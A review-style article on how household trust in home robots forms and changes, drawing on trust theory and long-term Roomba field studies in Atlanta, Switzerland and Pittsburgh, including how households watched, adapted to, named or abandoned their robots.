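# How household trust in home robots forms, grows and breaks over months of use

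## What trust in a home robot means and how studies measure it

Home robots are machines that move or act in a home and do something for the people who live there. The most familiar is the robot vacuum cleaner, on sale since the early 2000s. Social robots talk, play or keep people company, and care robots help older or disabled people with daily life. In 2026, homes also began to get general-purpose robots, which are meant to do many household tasks, including some they weren't specifically built for. How useful any of these robots is depends partly on trust. Someone who has to follow a robot from room to room saves little work, but an unwatched robot can do damage before anyone notices. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied robots in homes since the mid-2000s. Most of their long studies recorded whether people accepted or used the robot, which is different from trusting it.

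*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition of trust most often used in the field. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. People would not need to trust a robot that could not fail, or whose failures did no harm. Reliance is the behaviour of letting a robot act without checking it, helping it or doing the job oneself. Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect the two. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow, so trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it.

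A family may like its robot vacuum but never run it while everyone is out. They have accepted the robot, in the sense that they use it and would buy another. They rely on it to clean the floors when someone is home, but not when the house is empty. They may not trust it alone because it once pulled a lamp down by the cord, or they may have a different reason, such as a downstairs neighbour who sleeps in the daytime. Someone who saw only when the robot ran could not tell which.

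A family that names its robot vacuum and would be sad to see it go is attached to it, which is different from trusting it. Khan (2026), in *What Are We Measuring?*, argues that trust follows a robot's recent performance and can drop after one bad failure, while attachment builds slowly through repeated pleasant contact. Khan's clearest example is Paro, a robotic baby seal for people in care. Residents show distress when staff take it away, although they never depended on it for any task. Khan also proposes that attachment reduces the loss of trust after a failure. This is plausible but unproven, because Khan reports that no long-term study has yet recorded signs of attachment alongside a validated trust questionnaire.

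### When trust fits the robot

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the robot is. Overtrust exceeds the robot's reliability and leads to misuse. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust falls short of the robot's reliability and leads to disuse. (Lee and See call it "distrust", but a person can underrate a robot without feeling suspicious of it.) An owner who vacuums the whole floor again after the robot has cleaned it well is showing undertrust.

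Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust follows differences in reliability. A person can judge a robot's average reliability correctly and still have poor resolution. Suppose a robot succeeds at vacuuming 95 times in 100, at loading the dishwasher 70 times and at carrying glasses 45 times, and its owner guesses 75, 70 and 65. Both sets of figures average 70, but the owner's guesses span 10 points instead of 50. The owner will supervise the vacuuming too closely and lose many glasses by trusting the robot to carry them.

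A related idea is functional specificity, the degree to which an owner's trust distinguishes between a robot's functions. An owner who thinks the whole machine is "about 70% reliable" has low functional specificity, whereas one who judges its vacuuming and glass-carrying separately has more, even if those judgments are inaccurate. Lee and See add temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes over time and circumstance. A household shows temporal specificity if it trusts its vacuum on an ordinary day but picks up the phone chargers before running it on the morning after a party.

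For a robot with several jobs, it is useful to treat trust as task-graded: it varies with the robot's skill at each task and with how serious a mistake would be. Some theorists, however, don't count the seriousness of a mistake as part of trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts trust measures using a model in which perceived risk comes between the attitude of trust and the act of relying on the robot. In that model, a person may trust a robot equally with plastic cups and heirloom glasses but hand over only the cups. Someone who says "I wouldn't trust it with those" may trust the robot less with the glasses, or may trust it equally but find the risk too high, and an interviewer has to ask a further question to find out which.

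Some experimental evidence suggests that trust in a robot depends on the task. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust in a robot after it succeeded, after a scripted failure and after an apology. The apology restored most of the lost trust when the robot was delivering items, but only part of it when the robot was gathering information. The tasks imitated construction work, so the result is only weak evidence about robots in homes.

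People also draw on three kinds of evidence, according to Lee and See: what the machine does (performance), how it does it (process) and why somebody built it (purpose). Trust based on performance alone tends to be fragile, because after a bad week the owner has no other reason to trust the machine. An owner who understands that the vacuum gets lost in the dark has a reason to keep trusting it in daylight.

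### Why studies need months

An in-home deployment is a study in which people use a robot in their own homes without a researcher present. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) placed an autonomous robot with eight families, typically for about four days, to give reminders about family routines. That is long enough to learn whether the reminders came at a sensible moment, but too short to outlast the novelty effect, the extra interest and use that a new device gets at first and that fades within weeks. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of blind people using a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks, warns that this effect can make short trials misrepresent long-term adoption. It also notes that most evaluations of navigation aids last only a few hours.

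*Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009) followed robot vacuums in American homes for six months and concluded that routines took at least two months to settle. At two weeks children were still excitedly switching the machine on, but by two months they had stopped. Use changed little between the second month and the sixth, though people reported more technical problems and found more ways of coping with them. Two months may therefore be long enough to study use, but it looks too short to study trust, because much of the evidence on which a household could base its trust, the breakdowns and how they ended, comes later.

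### The measures and what they miss

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from signs. Rating scales are the cheapest and most common way to do this. People mark how far they agree with statements about the robot, or answer a single question about how much they trust it. Kohn and colleagues catalogued thirty measures of trust in automation and found that researchers' own custom questions were more common than any established instrument, which makes results hard to compare across studies. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of robot studies, found custom questions in 26.5% of the articles it covered. Established scales also have faults. The most frequently cited, a 12-item checklist, is biased towards favourable answers.

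Some of the questions may not make sense to the people answering them. In *Can you trust your trust measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) let participants mark questions as not applicable to the robot, or to robots in general. Participants did so, particularly on questionnaires about the social side of trust. Average scores showed no statistical difference, so a researcher looking only at averages would have missed this.

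Many scales reported as evidence on trust were written to measure something else. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviews 47 studies of older adults and robots that help mainly through social interaction. Several of these studies used questionnaires about acceptance to measure trust. One such questionnaire, the Almere, has 39 items on ten topics, of which trust is one, and the trust item quoted in the review is about whether the person would trust the robot's advice. A high total score is therefore weak evidence that a person would leave the robot unsupervised near a stove.

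It also matters when studies measure trust. Of the 24 studies in that review that used validated questionnaires, 14 used them only after people had met the robot, and five used the same questionnaire before and after. Researchers cannot use a single score at the end of six months to tell a household whose trust held steady from one that lost trust in the second month and regained it by the fifth.

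Diaries could fill that gap if people kept them. Sung and colleagues planned to have households record their experiences with a disposable camera or a scrapbook. In the first four households, only one person had recorded anything, and that was in their own diary. The others forgot. The researchers instead asked people to email when something unusual happened, and seven participants did. Such emails provide accounts of accidents and funny photographs, but they leave out the uneventful runs in between, which are probably the basis of trust in a robot vacuum.

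Most of the detail about life with robots comes from interviews, but these depend on participants' memories and can be skewed by politeness. Participants in the vacuum study tended to speak well of the robot, perhaps because they associated it with the visitors who had brought it. Some felt guilty about not using it and described what they should have done instead of what they did. For regular users, the robot had become so ordinary that they could no longer describe their habits. One woman kept no more track of it than of her refrigerator. The researchers got around this by asking people when the robot made a sound. Most users could describe the start, stop and low-battery signals, while some other participants did not know it made any noise.

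Usage logs, which the robot can store, are not distorted by what people forget or say to be polite. They record the date and length of each run, but not whether anyone was closely watching the robot or why a run did not happen. Logging can also affect the behavior it records. Sung and colleagues chose not to modify the vacuums in their study, and were glad of it when a participant whose robot had broken down accused them of programming it to fail. The accusation would have been much harder to answer if they had altered the machines.

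Of the behaviours Kohn and colleagues list, verification (checking the machine's work) and intervention (taking over from it) are the closest to reliance as defined above. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2022) describes an experiment designed around intervention. Participants watch a robot cut a banana with a sharp knife and pick out the right medicine. They press a red stop button whenever they feel unsafe or expect the robot to fail. Afterwards they answer a direct question about task-graded trust by going through a list of tasks and saying which they would trust the robot to do.

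Even these behaviours can have causes other than trust. Busy people check less because they have no attention to spare, and some evidence suggests that people with too little to do check more. Two people who both leave a robot alone may view it quite differently, a point *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* makes about reliance in general. These behaviours are also hard to observe in a home, where by design no researcher is in the room. It is sensible to combine methods, but only 23.5% of articles did so in the 2025 review that counted custom questions.

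### Less use, more trust

Use is the easiest thing to count over months, and it usually falls. Lost trust is sometimes the reason, but early use includes a good deal of play, which stops when the novelty wears off. Lee and See note that people may leave a trusted machine idle when starting it takes more effort than it saves. In research that Kohn and colleagues describe, people hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than their own ability to do the task. A household that buys a light cordless vacuum may use the robot less without changing its opinion of the robot.

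Suppose the family from earlier ran its vacuum five times a week in the first month, with the children watching, and runs it twice a week in the sixth, but now goes out while it works. Their trust has very likely risen even though their use has dropped by more than half. Someone who can no longer bend to clean, on the other hand, may run a robot every day despite thoroughly distrusting it, because the floor would otherwise stay dirty. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust and reliance generally rise and fall together across studies of automation, but that the strength of the link varies widely. For a home study, the share of unsupervised runs would be better evidence of trust than the number of runs.

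### Living with a robot and watching one on film

Much of what researchers report about trust in home robots comes from people who have never had one at home. Of the 47 studies that Gul and colleagues reviewed, only five took place in homes. Across all 47, 23 put participants with a real robot, 13 used simulators, pictures or videos, and 11 used no robot at all.

*Astro, I'm Home!* (Fischer, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) combined a two-month home stay with an online survey about trust. The study used Astro, Amazon's wheeled robot that maps, patrols and monitors a house. The researchers worked through the robot's tasks in the home to find where it was awkward to use, then made a film of 2 minutes 43 seconds that showed it finding its way around, interacting with people and monitoring the home, difficulties included. They showed the film online to 232 people and analysed the answers of 198.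 All the trust scores come from these viewers, so they do not measure how trust changed during the two months in the home.

Fischer and colleagues examined which attitudes best predict whether someone intends to use such a robot. Among other methods, they used a form of regression that shrinks the weight of weak predictors to zero. The predictors with the largest weights were how easy the robot seemed to use (0.15), trust (0.14) and how useful people expected it to be (0.13). The model accounted for about 76% of the variation in intention among the answers used to build it and about 55% among answers held back to test it. So trust and intention are linked in people forming a first impression, though some of that link is to be expected when the same person answers both sets of questions in one sitting.

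The viewers had nothing at stake, because the robot could not bump their furniture, wake their baby or film their hallway. By Lee and See's definition, a person who cannot be harmed is not yet in a position to trust, so the viewers' scores are better read as expectations, like a buyer's in a shop. Those expectations matter for sales, and households start with them, but they cannot show how trust changes after repeated failures or many uneventful successes.

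Moorman and colleagues planned to show the knife and the medicine to some participants in person and to others on video. They predicted that participants in the same room as the robot would trust it less.

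## Robot vacuums in American homes

The six-month vacuum study that Sung and colleagues described in *Robots in the Wild* ran in and around Atlanta between June 2007 and August 2008. The Georgia Institute of Technology researchers gave each of 30 households a Roomba, iRobot's disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) gives the fullest account of the study. The researchers were studying acceptance, and they asked people to rate how useful, intelligent and entertaining the robot was, among other things, but not how far they trusted it. Evidence about trust has to come from what people did: whether they followed the robot around, prepared rooms for it, went out while it ran or stopped using it.

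### The households and the visits

On the first visit, the researchers interviewed the adults, toured the home and asked for a floor plan on which the household marked where it expected to run the robot. About a week later they brought the Roomba and watched people unpack it and switch it on. They returned after two weeks, two months and six months, each time with the floor plan, the rating questions and a checklist of things people do with Roombas, from giving demonstrations to dressing the robot up. One household dropped out after the fourth visit, so the researchers made 149 visits in all.

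All but two of the 48 adults had a college degree, about half of the households earned more than $100,000 a year, and seven had a regular cleaner. The researchers recruited through word of mouth, mailing lists, Craigslist and referrals from participants, so some participants were friends. They excluded anyone who already owned a robotic appliance or planned to move within six months. Only two of the homes were apartments. Households got the robot for free and could keep it after the study. The study is therefore a poor guide to people in small apartments, and to owners who bought their robot and want their money back when it breaks.

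Other researchers later did the same kind of study abroad. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* repeated it in nine Swiss homes. *Adaptation Profiles in First-Time Robot Users* (Montalván, Shin and colleagues, 2017) followed four families in Peru and four in South Korea, and found five distinct patterns of adaptation where earlier work had described one.

Sung and colleagues divide a household's time with the robot into four stages. In pre-adoption, people form expectations. In adoption, they use the robot for the first time. In adaptation, which lasts about a month, they try things out and make changes to the home. In use and retention, the robot has a settled routine. The researchers took these stages from earlier writing on how people adopt new technology and sorted their interview transcripts by stage. The study describes each stage in detail but doesn't test whether households really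 go through four.

### The first run

Before the robot arrived, people expected it to take over the vacuuming. They vacuumed about once a week on average, but planned to run the robot every day with hardly any effort. Every household marked the entire indoor area on its floor plan for the robot to clean. Participants who knew something about robots did not expect it to clean better than an ordinary vacuum. Six who had never heard of robot vacuums took their ideas from films and fiction, and expected abilities such as detecting dirt from a distance.

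People also worried beforehand about whether the robot could handle their floors, wires and toys, and whether it would last. Some had kept the same vacuum cleaner for more than ten years.

Once the Roomba was on the floor, household members began testing it. They followed it around the house and opened the dust bin to see how much it had picked up. They ran it over door thresholds and near staircases, where they thought it might have trouble. Parents put their own feet under it to see whether it was safe. All 16 households with pets ran it in front of the animals and watched how they reacted, and one participant with chemically treated concrete floors checked for scratches from the brush.

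People came closest to working out how far they could trust the robot when they ran these tests, many of which focused on things they stood to lose. But the tests were weak. The first run lasted about 15 minutes at most, and a robot that fell down the stairs on one approach in 20 would have a 95% chance of passing a single trial there.

The adults rated the robot from 1 to 7 before they unpacked it and again after this first run. Ratings of its intelligence rose from 3.6 to 4.04, of entertainment value from 4.27 to 4.75 and of emotional attachment from 3.92 to 4.42. The first attachment rating can only be an expectation, because the robot was still in its box. Usefulness for cleaning rose from 4.93 to 5.19 and ease of use from 5.13 to 5.35, but these rises were small enough to be due to chance. A quarter of an hour with the robot made people fonder of it and more impressed by its intelligence,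 without clearly changing their view of how well it would clean. Politeness towards the visitors may have raised all the scores.

### Preparing the home

Workarounds are changes people make to a home, a task or a routine so that a robot can work. In Atlanta they began during the first run, when people picked up wires and took away rugs as the robot moved around. Forlizzi and DiSalvo had seen owners clear obstacles for a Roomba in an earlier field study, *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (2006). Over the next month the Atlanta households found out what else the robot could not handle. They had to repeat some remedies before every run, such as folding back area rugs, picking up clutter or blocking the robot's way with toy cars. Other remedies lasted, such as putting a book under a lamp so that the robot would stop getting stuck on it, or even cutting the tassels off a rug. By the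 sixth month the repeated chores had become habits, and people folded the rugs and put away the wires quickly before each run.

Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) interviewed 30 Roomba enthusiasts for *My Roomba Is Rambo* and found that 27 had altered their homes for the robot. One threw away a shaggy living-room rug, another taped down the carpet tassels before every run, and another bought a new refrigerator with enough space underneath for the robot. Such changes were less common among the 379 ordinary owners whom Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed for *Housewives or Technophiles?* (2008), of whom 180 had changed something at home. Of these 180, 38 had made their changes before using the robot, so a workaround is not always a response to a failure the owner has seen.

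Workarounds such as clearing away wires make a robot more reliable in a particular home, which gives people better grounds for trusting it there. They can also look like a sign of distrust, because they would be unnecessary if the robot could deal with the wires itself. One enthusiast took his Roomba to his parents' house soon after he bought it and became very protective of it, because the rooms were full of things it could choke or get stuck on. He sensibly limited his trust in the robot to the home he had prepared for it.

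The area that people cleaned with the robot also shrank. One Atlanta family had marked all three floors of its house, leaving out only the garage. After six months, the family ran the Roomba only in busy areas such as the living room and the kitchen. The robot could not map a house, so households began running it in one room at a time and switching rooms between runs. People may have stopped trusting the robot in the bedrooms, or the kitchen may just get dirtier. A household that moves its robot from room to room may also still cover the whole floor in a week.

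The same family kept its Roomba under a table by the front door, so they would see it on the way out and remember to switch it on. "And when you come back, the house is clean," they said. They had given up on using it to clean the whole house, but they fully relied on it in the rooms where they still used it, letting it work with nobody home. That reliance would be easy to miss in a floor plan that shows only a smaller patch of colour.

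Some owners in the survey described similar arrangements. Before they had a robot, they vacuumed when they had time at home, mostly at weekends. Afterwards, they also ran the robot while they were at work, the children were at school or everyone was asleep. These accounts come from open comments, so there is no count of how many owners did this or how many watched the robot for a few weeks first.

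### Damage in the first month

The robots had accidents in homes that people had not yet adapted for them. One broke a full-length mirror, and others sucked up toys or damaged furniture. Sung and colleagues had the impression that households were more forgiving of accidents in this period because people saw them as part of the robot getting to know the house, not as a sign of limited intelligence.

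That explanation was wrong. The robot could not map the house, so it was not learning its way around, and a second mirror in the same place would have been in just as much danger in the sixth month. People forgave the robot because they misunderstood how it worked. But they did not put up a new mirror and wait for the robot to improve, as their belief implied they could. They took steps to prevent another accident, which was right because the robot would have gone on making the same mistake.

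It is hard to know how much weight to give the forgiveness, because the researchers do not report how many households felt this way and had no comparable group whose mirror broke in the fifth month. The robot was also new and free, and either could have made people patient.

The enthusiasts were patient for longer and more realistic. They hoped the robot would be reliable but did not expect it to work flawlessly. Most of them spent about 15 minutes cleaning its brushes, bin and motors nearly every time they used it, partly to prevent what they called the "Circle Dance", in which a Roomba with dust in its sensors circles on one spot. They also watched it and freed it when it got stuck under a chair. Several said they worried about it or felt sorry for it. One woman had bought a Roomba when it first came out, about five years earlier. The early models did not last, and she kept buying replacements,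 which looks more like attachment than trust.

### Households that stopped

Before the robot arrived, one man in Atlanta said he would rather not use it if he had to clear wires off the floor first. He stopped using it after a few runs because he had to pick up clutter each time. He had a fair idea of what the robot could do, and decided that the preparation was more trouble than the cleaning was worth. There is no sign that he lost trust in it.

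Another participant liked how the Roomba cleaned but gave it up after five months because it kept breaking down. She had been very enthusiastic at first. The day after delivery, she wrote to tell the researchers she had renamed the robot from Andreas to Ricky, and she later sent them news articles about robots. Her household also accused the researchers of programming the machine to fail. When they asked her to try to fix it herself first, she replied that she was disabled, busy and did not know where the manual was. She could trust Ricky to clean well when it worked, but she could not count on it to work on any given day, which mattered more because she needed the help.

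The couple in another household spent a long time repairing their Roomba after it ran into water and stopped working in the fifth month. When it worked again, they bought it a decorative cover as a reward. Both households had liked their robots and had a serious failure, but only the couple managed to fix the problem. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that how a breakdown ends matters.

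Children's enthusiasm did not guarantee that a family would keep using its robot. In one family, two girls aged 9 and 12 became the main users. They learned from the manual how to empty the bin and change the filters, and their parents let them run the robot as a reward for finishing their homework. The younger girl decorated the robot, "Roonie", to look masculine because she thought of it as a boy. At two weeks the family ticked 10 of the 11 activities on the researchers' checklist. At the last visit they ticked none, not even cleaning, and Sung and colleagues do not explain why.

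Some people used the robot less for reasons unrelated to how well it worked. One man thought its cheap plastic look spoiled his high-end décor, so he hid it behind the furniture and ran it less. Another household barely used its Roomba for four months, then took it to a cottage in the fifth and began using it regularly. A researcher who stopped observing at four months would have counted that household as having abandoned its robot. *Domestic Robot Ecology* does not report how many of the 30 households stopped for good.

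### Names and attachment

The Atlanta households soon began to anthropomorphize their Roombas, or treat them as if they had human or animal qualities. Within two weeks, 13 households had named their Roomba and 19 were talking to it. Only six new names appeared after that, and by the sixth month the number of households talking to the robot had fallen to 12. Use held steady after the second month, so some households evidently stopped talking to the robot but kept running it.

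The early figures may be inflated. *Pimp My Roomba* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2009) reports that 15 of the 30 households received a kit of stickers and lettering, with coupons for decorative covers and a booklet about owners who had named and dressed their robots, which the researchers went through with each household. Six of these households decorated their Roomba, compared with none of the 15 without a kit, although two of the latter asked whether they were allowed to buy a cover. Naming may have needed less encouragement than ordering a cover, but the published naming count doesn't separate the two groups, and all 30 households saw naming on the checklist.

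People who decorated the robot said they felt closer to it. One teenage boy thought it could "get more stuff done better cuz it's closer to human now", although a cover does not improve a vacuum cleaner's suction. His remark is a small example of how a lifelike appearance might lead someone to trust a robot more than it deserves.

How common it is for owners to name their robot vacuums depends heavily on whom researchers ask. To find enthusiasts for *My Roomba Is Rambo*, the team read 760 messages on an online forum for Roomba owners and looked for people who wrote about their robots with affection. They interviewed 18 by telephone and sent questions to 12 by email. Some of the 30 lived in Britain, Finland or Austria. Three listed their Roomba as a member of the household, giving its name and age. The researchers acknowledge that these enthusiasts may not resemble other owners. The survey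 drew on a wider group, but over 90% of its responses came through an advertisement on San Francisco's Craigslist. Respondents in the United States received a $5 coffee-shop gift card.

| Sample | Named the robot | Talked to it | Changed the home for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Atlanta households with a free Roomba | 13 within two weeks | 19 at two weeks, 12 at six months | no total given |
| 30 enthusiasts from an owners' forum | 21 | no total given | 27 |
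| 379 owners in an online survey | 87 (23%) | 42 (11%) | 180 (48%) |

The survey's lower figures are probably closer to the truth for American owners, but its sample was also limited. Four in five respondents had owned a Roomba for a year or less, and Sung and colleagues note that they still needed to hear from people who had given up using one. Owners who had stopped years earlier had little reason to answer the advertisement.

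Respondents who had named their Roomba were somewhat more satisfied with it, averaging 4.99 on a seven-point scale against 4.57 for the rest. The researchers could not tell whether naming the robot made people happier with it or happy owners were more likely to name it. The gap was much larger between owners who always did extra vacuuming by hand, who averaged 3.63, and those who rarely did, who averaged 5.13. Owners often gave specific reasons for the extra vacuuming, such as corners, stairs, pet hair, or a quick clean before guests came. Many of them relied on the robot for open floor and did the rest themselves, which makes sense because the robot is round and cannot climb stairs.

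Attachment could still affect trust indirectly. In Atlanta, people who went on treating the Roomba as a social being were likely to put more work into maintaining it, and many of its faults came from poor maintenance. Some households kept its cleaning brush next to their keys as a reminder. If fond owners keep their robots cleaner, and cleaner robots break down less, those owners end up with robots that deserve more trust. But people could just as well have grown fond of the robots that happened to work.

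### A robot against a stick vacuum

Any new vacuum cleaner might change a household's habits for a while. To find out what a robot adds, Forlizzi studied six families after each received either a Roomba or a Hoover Flair, a light upright vacuum (*How robotic products become social products*, 2007). She went back after one, three, six and twelve months (*The Product Ecology*, 2008).

The Flair changed nobody's routine. With the Roomba, more men and younger people joined in the cleaning, and older women gave up fixed cleaning times and cleaned when they had the chance. *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, a LiveScience article produced with the National Science Foundation, which funded the research, describes some of the families. A 13-year-old girl gradually took over the robot and moved it into her bedroom, and her mother reported that the girl now cleaned the room every week without nagging.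 One family named its robot Robby, and a woman called hers Manuel, partly because it was "doing the work of a person". A couple in their eighties bought a second Roomba for upstairs. The least impressed family lived in an older house with many fringed rugs and concluded that the robot's designers had not had that kind of house in mind.

Forlizzi thought that the robot's autonomy probably explained the difference, since the two machines could clean about equally well. Novelty is another possible cause, because robots were less familiar than stick vacuums in 2007. But the Roomba was still in use a year later, long after the novelty should have faded, while the Hoover had been replaced by another vacuum cleaner. Six families in Pittsburgh and Harrisburg are too few to establish the cause. However, two households stopped using vacuum cleaners they already had, which is better evidence of reliance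 than giving the robot a name, because it left them with less to fall back on when the robot broke down.

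## Robot vacuums in nine Swiss homes

Unlike the Atlanta study, a smaller study in Switzerland counted the households that gave up their robot. In 2011, researchers at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, gave a Roomba to each of nine households in and around the city that were interested in trying one. Six months later, only three were using it regularly. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, which reports the results, is also a study of acceptance and use, and no participants rated how much they trusted the robot. But it gives more detail than the Atlanta study about when people watched the robot and when they stopped it.

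### Visits and diaries

The nine households had 30 members, half of them children. The researchers recruited them by word of mouth, email and a school newsletter, and chose a mix of households: a man living alone, a retired woman with a dog and two tortoises, a couple with cats, a single father and five two-parent families. The five visits followed the Atlanta schedule, from a week before delivery to six months after it. One family moved abroad after five months, which left 44 interviews of an hour or more each.

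Before most visits, the households also kept a diary of who cleaned what, when, for how long and with which tool. Diaries had failed in Atlanta, but the Swiss households recorded 634 cleaning tasks, 193 of them involving the robot, perhaps because they only had to write for a week or two at a time. Keeping the diaries probably also made them clean more than usual. The ordinary vacuum cleaner's share of all cleaning tasks fell from 17% before the robot arrived to 8% at six months, and the researchers suspected that taking part in the study had inflated the early figure. It could also have inflated early use of the robot.

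Like the Atlanta team, the researchers did not have the robots record their own use. Fink (2014) explains in *Dynamics of Human-Robot Interaction in Domestic Environments*, a doctoral thesis based partly on this study, that participants who knew about such recording might have felt obliged to run the robot, or might have suspected other tampering and trusted it less.

### An adopter, an occasional user and a rejecter

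At the end of the study, the researchers sorted the households by how they used the robot. Three were adopters, who had made it part of their cleaning routine and would have bought one. Four were occasional users, who would not have bought one but all wanted to keep theirs. Two were rejecters, who had stopped using it. All three groups ran the robot more than once a day at first, but by two months only the adopters were still using it about daily.

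The man who lived alone was an adopter. He was 40, worked in IT and had a tiny flat full of corners and door sills, which suited the robot badly. Before the study he had vacuumed once a month, when his phone reminded him. In the first days with the robot, he often came home from work to find it stuck. Each time he worked out what had stopped it and fixed that spot, and after a week it could handle the flat. For the whole six months, he lifted his coffee table onto the sofa before every run. He relied on the robot before it was reliable, which was reasonable because a failed run did little harm. The floor was no dirtier than it would have been anyway, and he learned what to move next time.

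The retired woman, who was 71, counted as an occasional user. She had a lot to gain from a light robot, because her ordinary vacuum cleaner was heavy and she kept it in the basement. She was also fonder of her robot than anyone else in the study. She liked the Roomba's noise because it meant the robot was working, and she picked up dust alongside it because she felt bad about letting it work alone. Before a holiday she phoned the researchers to ask whether a neighbour should take the robot, so that it would not lack attention. Yet she hardly relied on it. She ran it only in the kitchen, for fear that it would leave marks on her Persian carpets, and after about three months she stopped using it. Some time after the study she gave it back, because she wasn't using it and her new dog was afraid of it.

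One of the households that rejected the robot was a couple of about 30 with a small son. They vacuumed almost every day, and their flat had large open spaces and little clutter. During the first run, the robot got stuck in a big leaf of a plant on the floor and damaged it. The mother shouted at the robot and came to see it as a "mean" device that ate plants. She did not want to run it while she was out because she disliked coming home to surprises, but its noise annoyed her when she was in. The family gave up on the robot after two weeks.

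Fink had the impression that the mother rejected the robot as soon as it damaged the plant. That may be right, but the mother was also convinced that nobody could clean as well as she did, and she accepted no help from her husband or a cleaning service. She might well have given up the robot even if the plant had survived. Some Atlanta households forgave worse damage in the first month, so an early accident alone does not determine whether a household gives up its robot.

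### Ratings over six months

The participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 at each stage. Fifteen people gave usable ratings.

| Average rating | Before seeing it | After first run | Two weeks | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Intelligence | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Fun | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
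| Impact on the household | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Overall impression | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Usefulness rose after the first run but had fallen well below its starting point by the sixth month. Ease of use stayed high, yet many people stopped believing that the robot would change much at home.

These shifts are small, and the group was small too. If opinions had not really changed, chance alone would produce shifts as large as those in impact about 2% of the time, and as large as those in usefulness about 5% of the time. The other four scales showed weaker changes. Because the researchers tested six scales, a cautious reader would want a figure below 1% before ruling out chance, and none of the scales reaches it. The 15 raters' answers were also not independent, since families filled in the scales together and younger children seemed to copy their parents. Fink concedes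 that a different statistical method might have accounted for this better.

Women did 67% of the recorded runs but rated the robot less useful than men did, with an average of 4.4 against 5.2, though the gap could be due to chance. Men tended to credit the robot with detecting stairs and finding its way back to the charger. Women more often judged it by how clean the floor was, and one objected that it could not be smart if it did not see where the dirt was. Members of one household may therefore judge the same robot on different evidence.

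Before anyone had seen the robot, people in the households that later rejected it rated their overall impression of it highest, at an average of 5.7, and later adopters rated it lowest, at 4.5. Over the whole study the order reversed, with adopters averaging 6.2 and rejecters 3.8. The researchers suggest that the robot disappointed people who expected a lot and pleasantly surprised those who expected less.

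Households' expectations of how the robot would behave may help explain why some adopted it and others rejected it. Most participants expected it to finish one room before starting the next, pass over each spot once, and clean better and faster than their own vacuum cleaner. These Roombas steered at random and would leave a patch of crumbs before clearing it. On the second visit, the researchers asked people to draw the path they thought the robot would take. One family that later adopted the robot expected it to go everywhere at random and stay longer where there was more dirt. One household that rejected it expected a systematic route along the walls with right-angled turns.

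The evidence for the link is thin, because only two households rejected the robot. Even if expectations had nothing to do with the outcome, the three groups would fall into this order about one time in six. Sex may also be part of the explanation. Men expected more of the robot than women did (5.7 against 4.8), and only one of the seven people in the two rejecting households was female. The second of those households also fits the link poorly. It belonged to the single father, a teacher with a background in robotics, whose expectations the researchers thought were more realistic than other people's. But his was also the household that expected right-angled turns, so the evidence about his expectations is mixed. Until the link is tested in many more households, it is a poor basis for predicting who will keep a robot.

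### Watching the robot and stopping it

Everyone watched the robot's first runs. People let it bump into a foot, and when nothing bad happened, they knelt down and touched it with their hands. Some put it on a table to see whether it would drive off the edge.

By two months, the households had split into two groups. Fink's slides from halfway through the study, *A robot at home?* (2011), sum up the adopters' approach as "I switch it on and leave." The adopters ran the robot every day or every other day, usually for 30 to 60 minutes, and let it run until it stopped by itself. The slides sum up the other households' approach as "You have to observe it!" These households used the robot now and then for 10 to 20 minutes and switched it off by hand.

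Watching the robot was unpleasant, however, because it was loud. Some people disliked running it while they were out, either because it felt like an intrusion on their privacy or because they were uneasy about an electrical device moving around unsupervised. They had no good time to run it, since the noise bothered them when they stayed in. The adopters ran it while they were out. One family with three young children first tried running it downstairs at night, so that the children could not interfere with it, but the noise woke the parents. After that, they switched it on when they went out for a walk.

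According to *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, a third of the 141 runs with a usable duration in the diaries lasted 15 minutes or less, which the researchers attributed to people stopping the robot by hand. Fink's later thesis gives the share as 20%, perhaps because it groups runs recorded as exactly 15 minutes with longer ones. Many durations were estimates, since people who had gone out did not see the robot finish.

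A short run is also weak evidence of distrust. People often wanted the robot only to clean up crumbs under the table, as they might with a dustpan. But they expected it to be as fast as they were, and when it moved away with the crumbs still there, most were disappointed and eventually used it less. Three households experimented, for instance by moving the chairs and giving the robot half an hour around the dining table instead of two minutes, and it cleaned better. One of the three, the family with the damaged plant, still rejected it.

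Close watching may therefore have kept some people's trust lower than the robot's cleaning justified. Someone who stands over a robot that moves at random sees every crumb it misses, and if they switch it off after ten minutes they never see what it can do in an hour, while someone who goes out sees only the floor at the end. Fink makes a similar point, that a robot left alone can follow a path that would look senseless to an observer. It is equally possible that people left the robot alone because they had already found that it worked in their home, and a study of nine households is too small to show which came first. A simple trial could test this by asking half of a group of new owners to go out during the first ten runs, then comparing how many in each half still use the robot months later.

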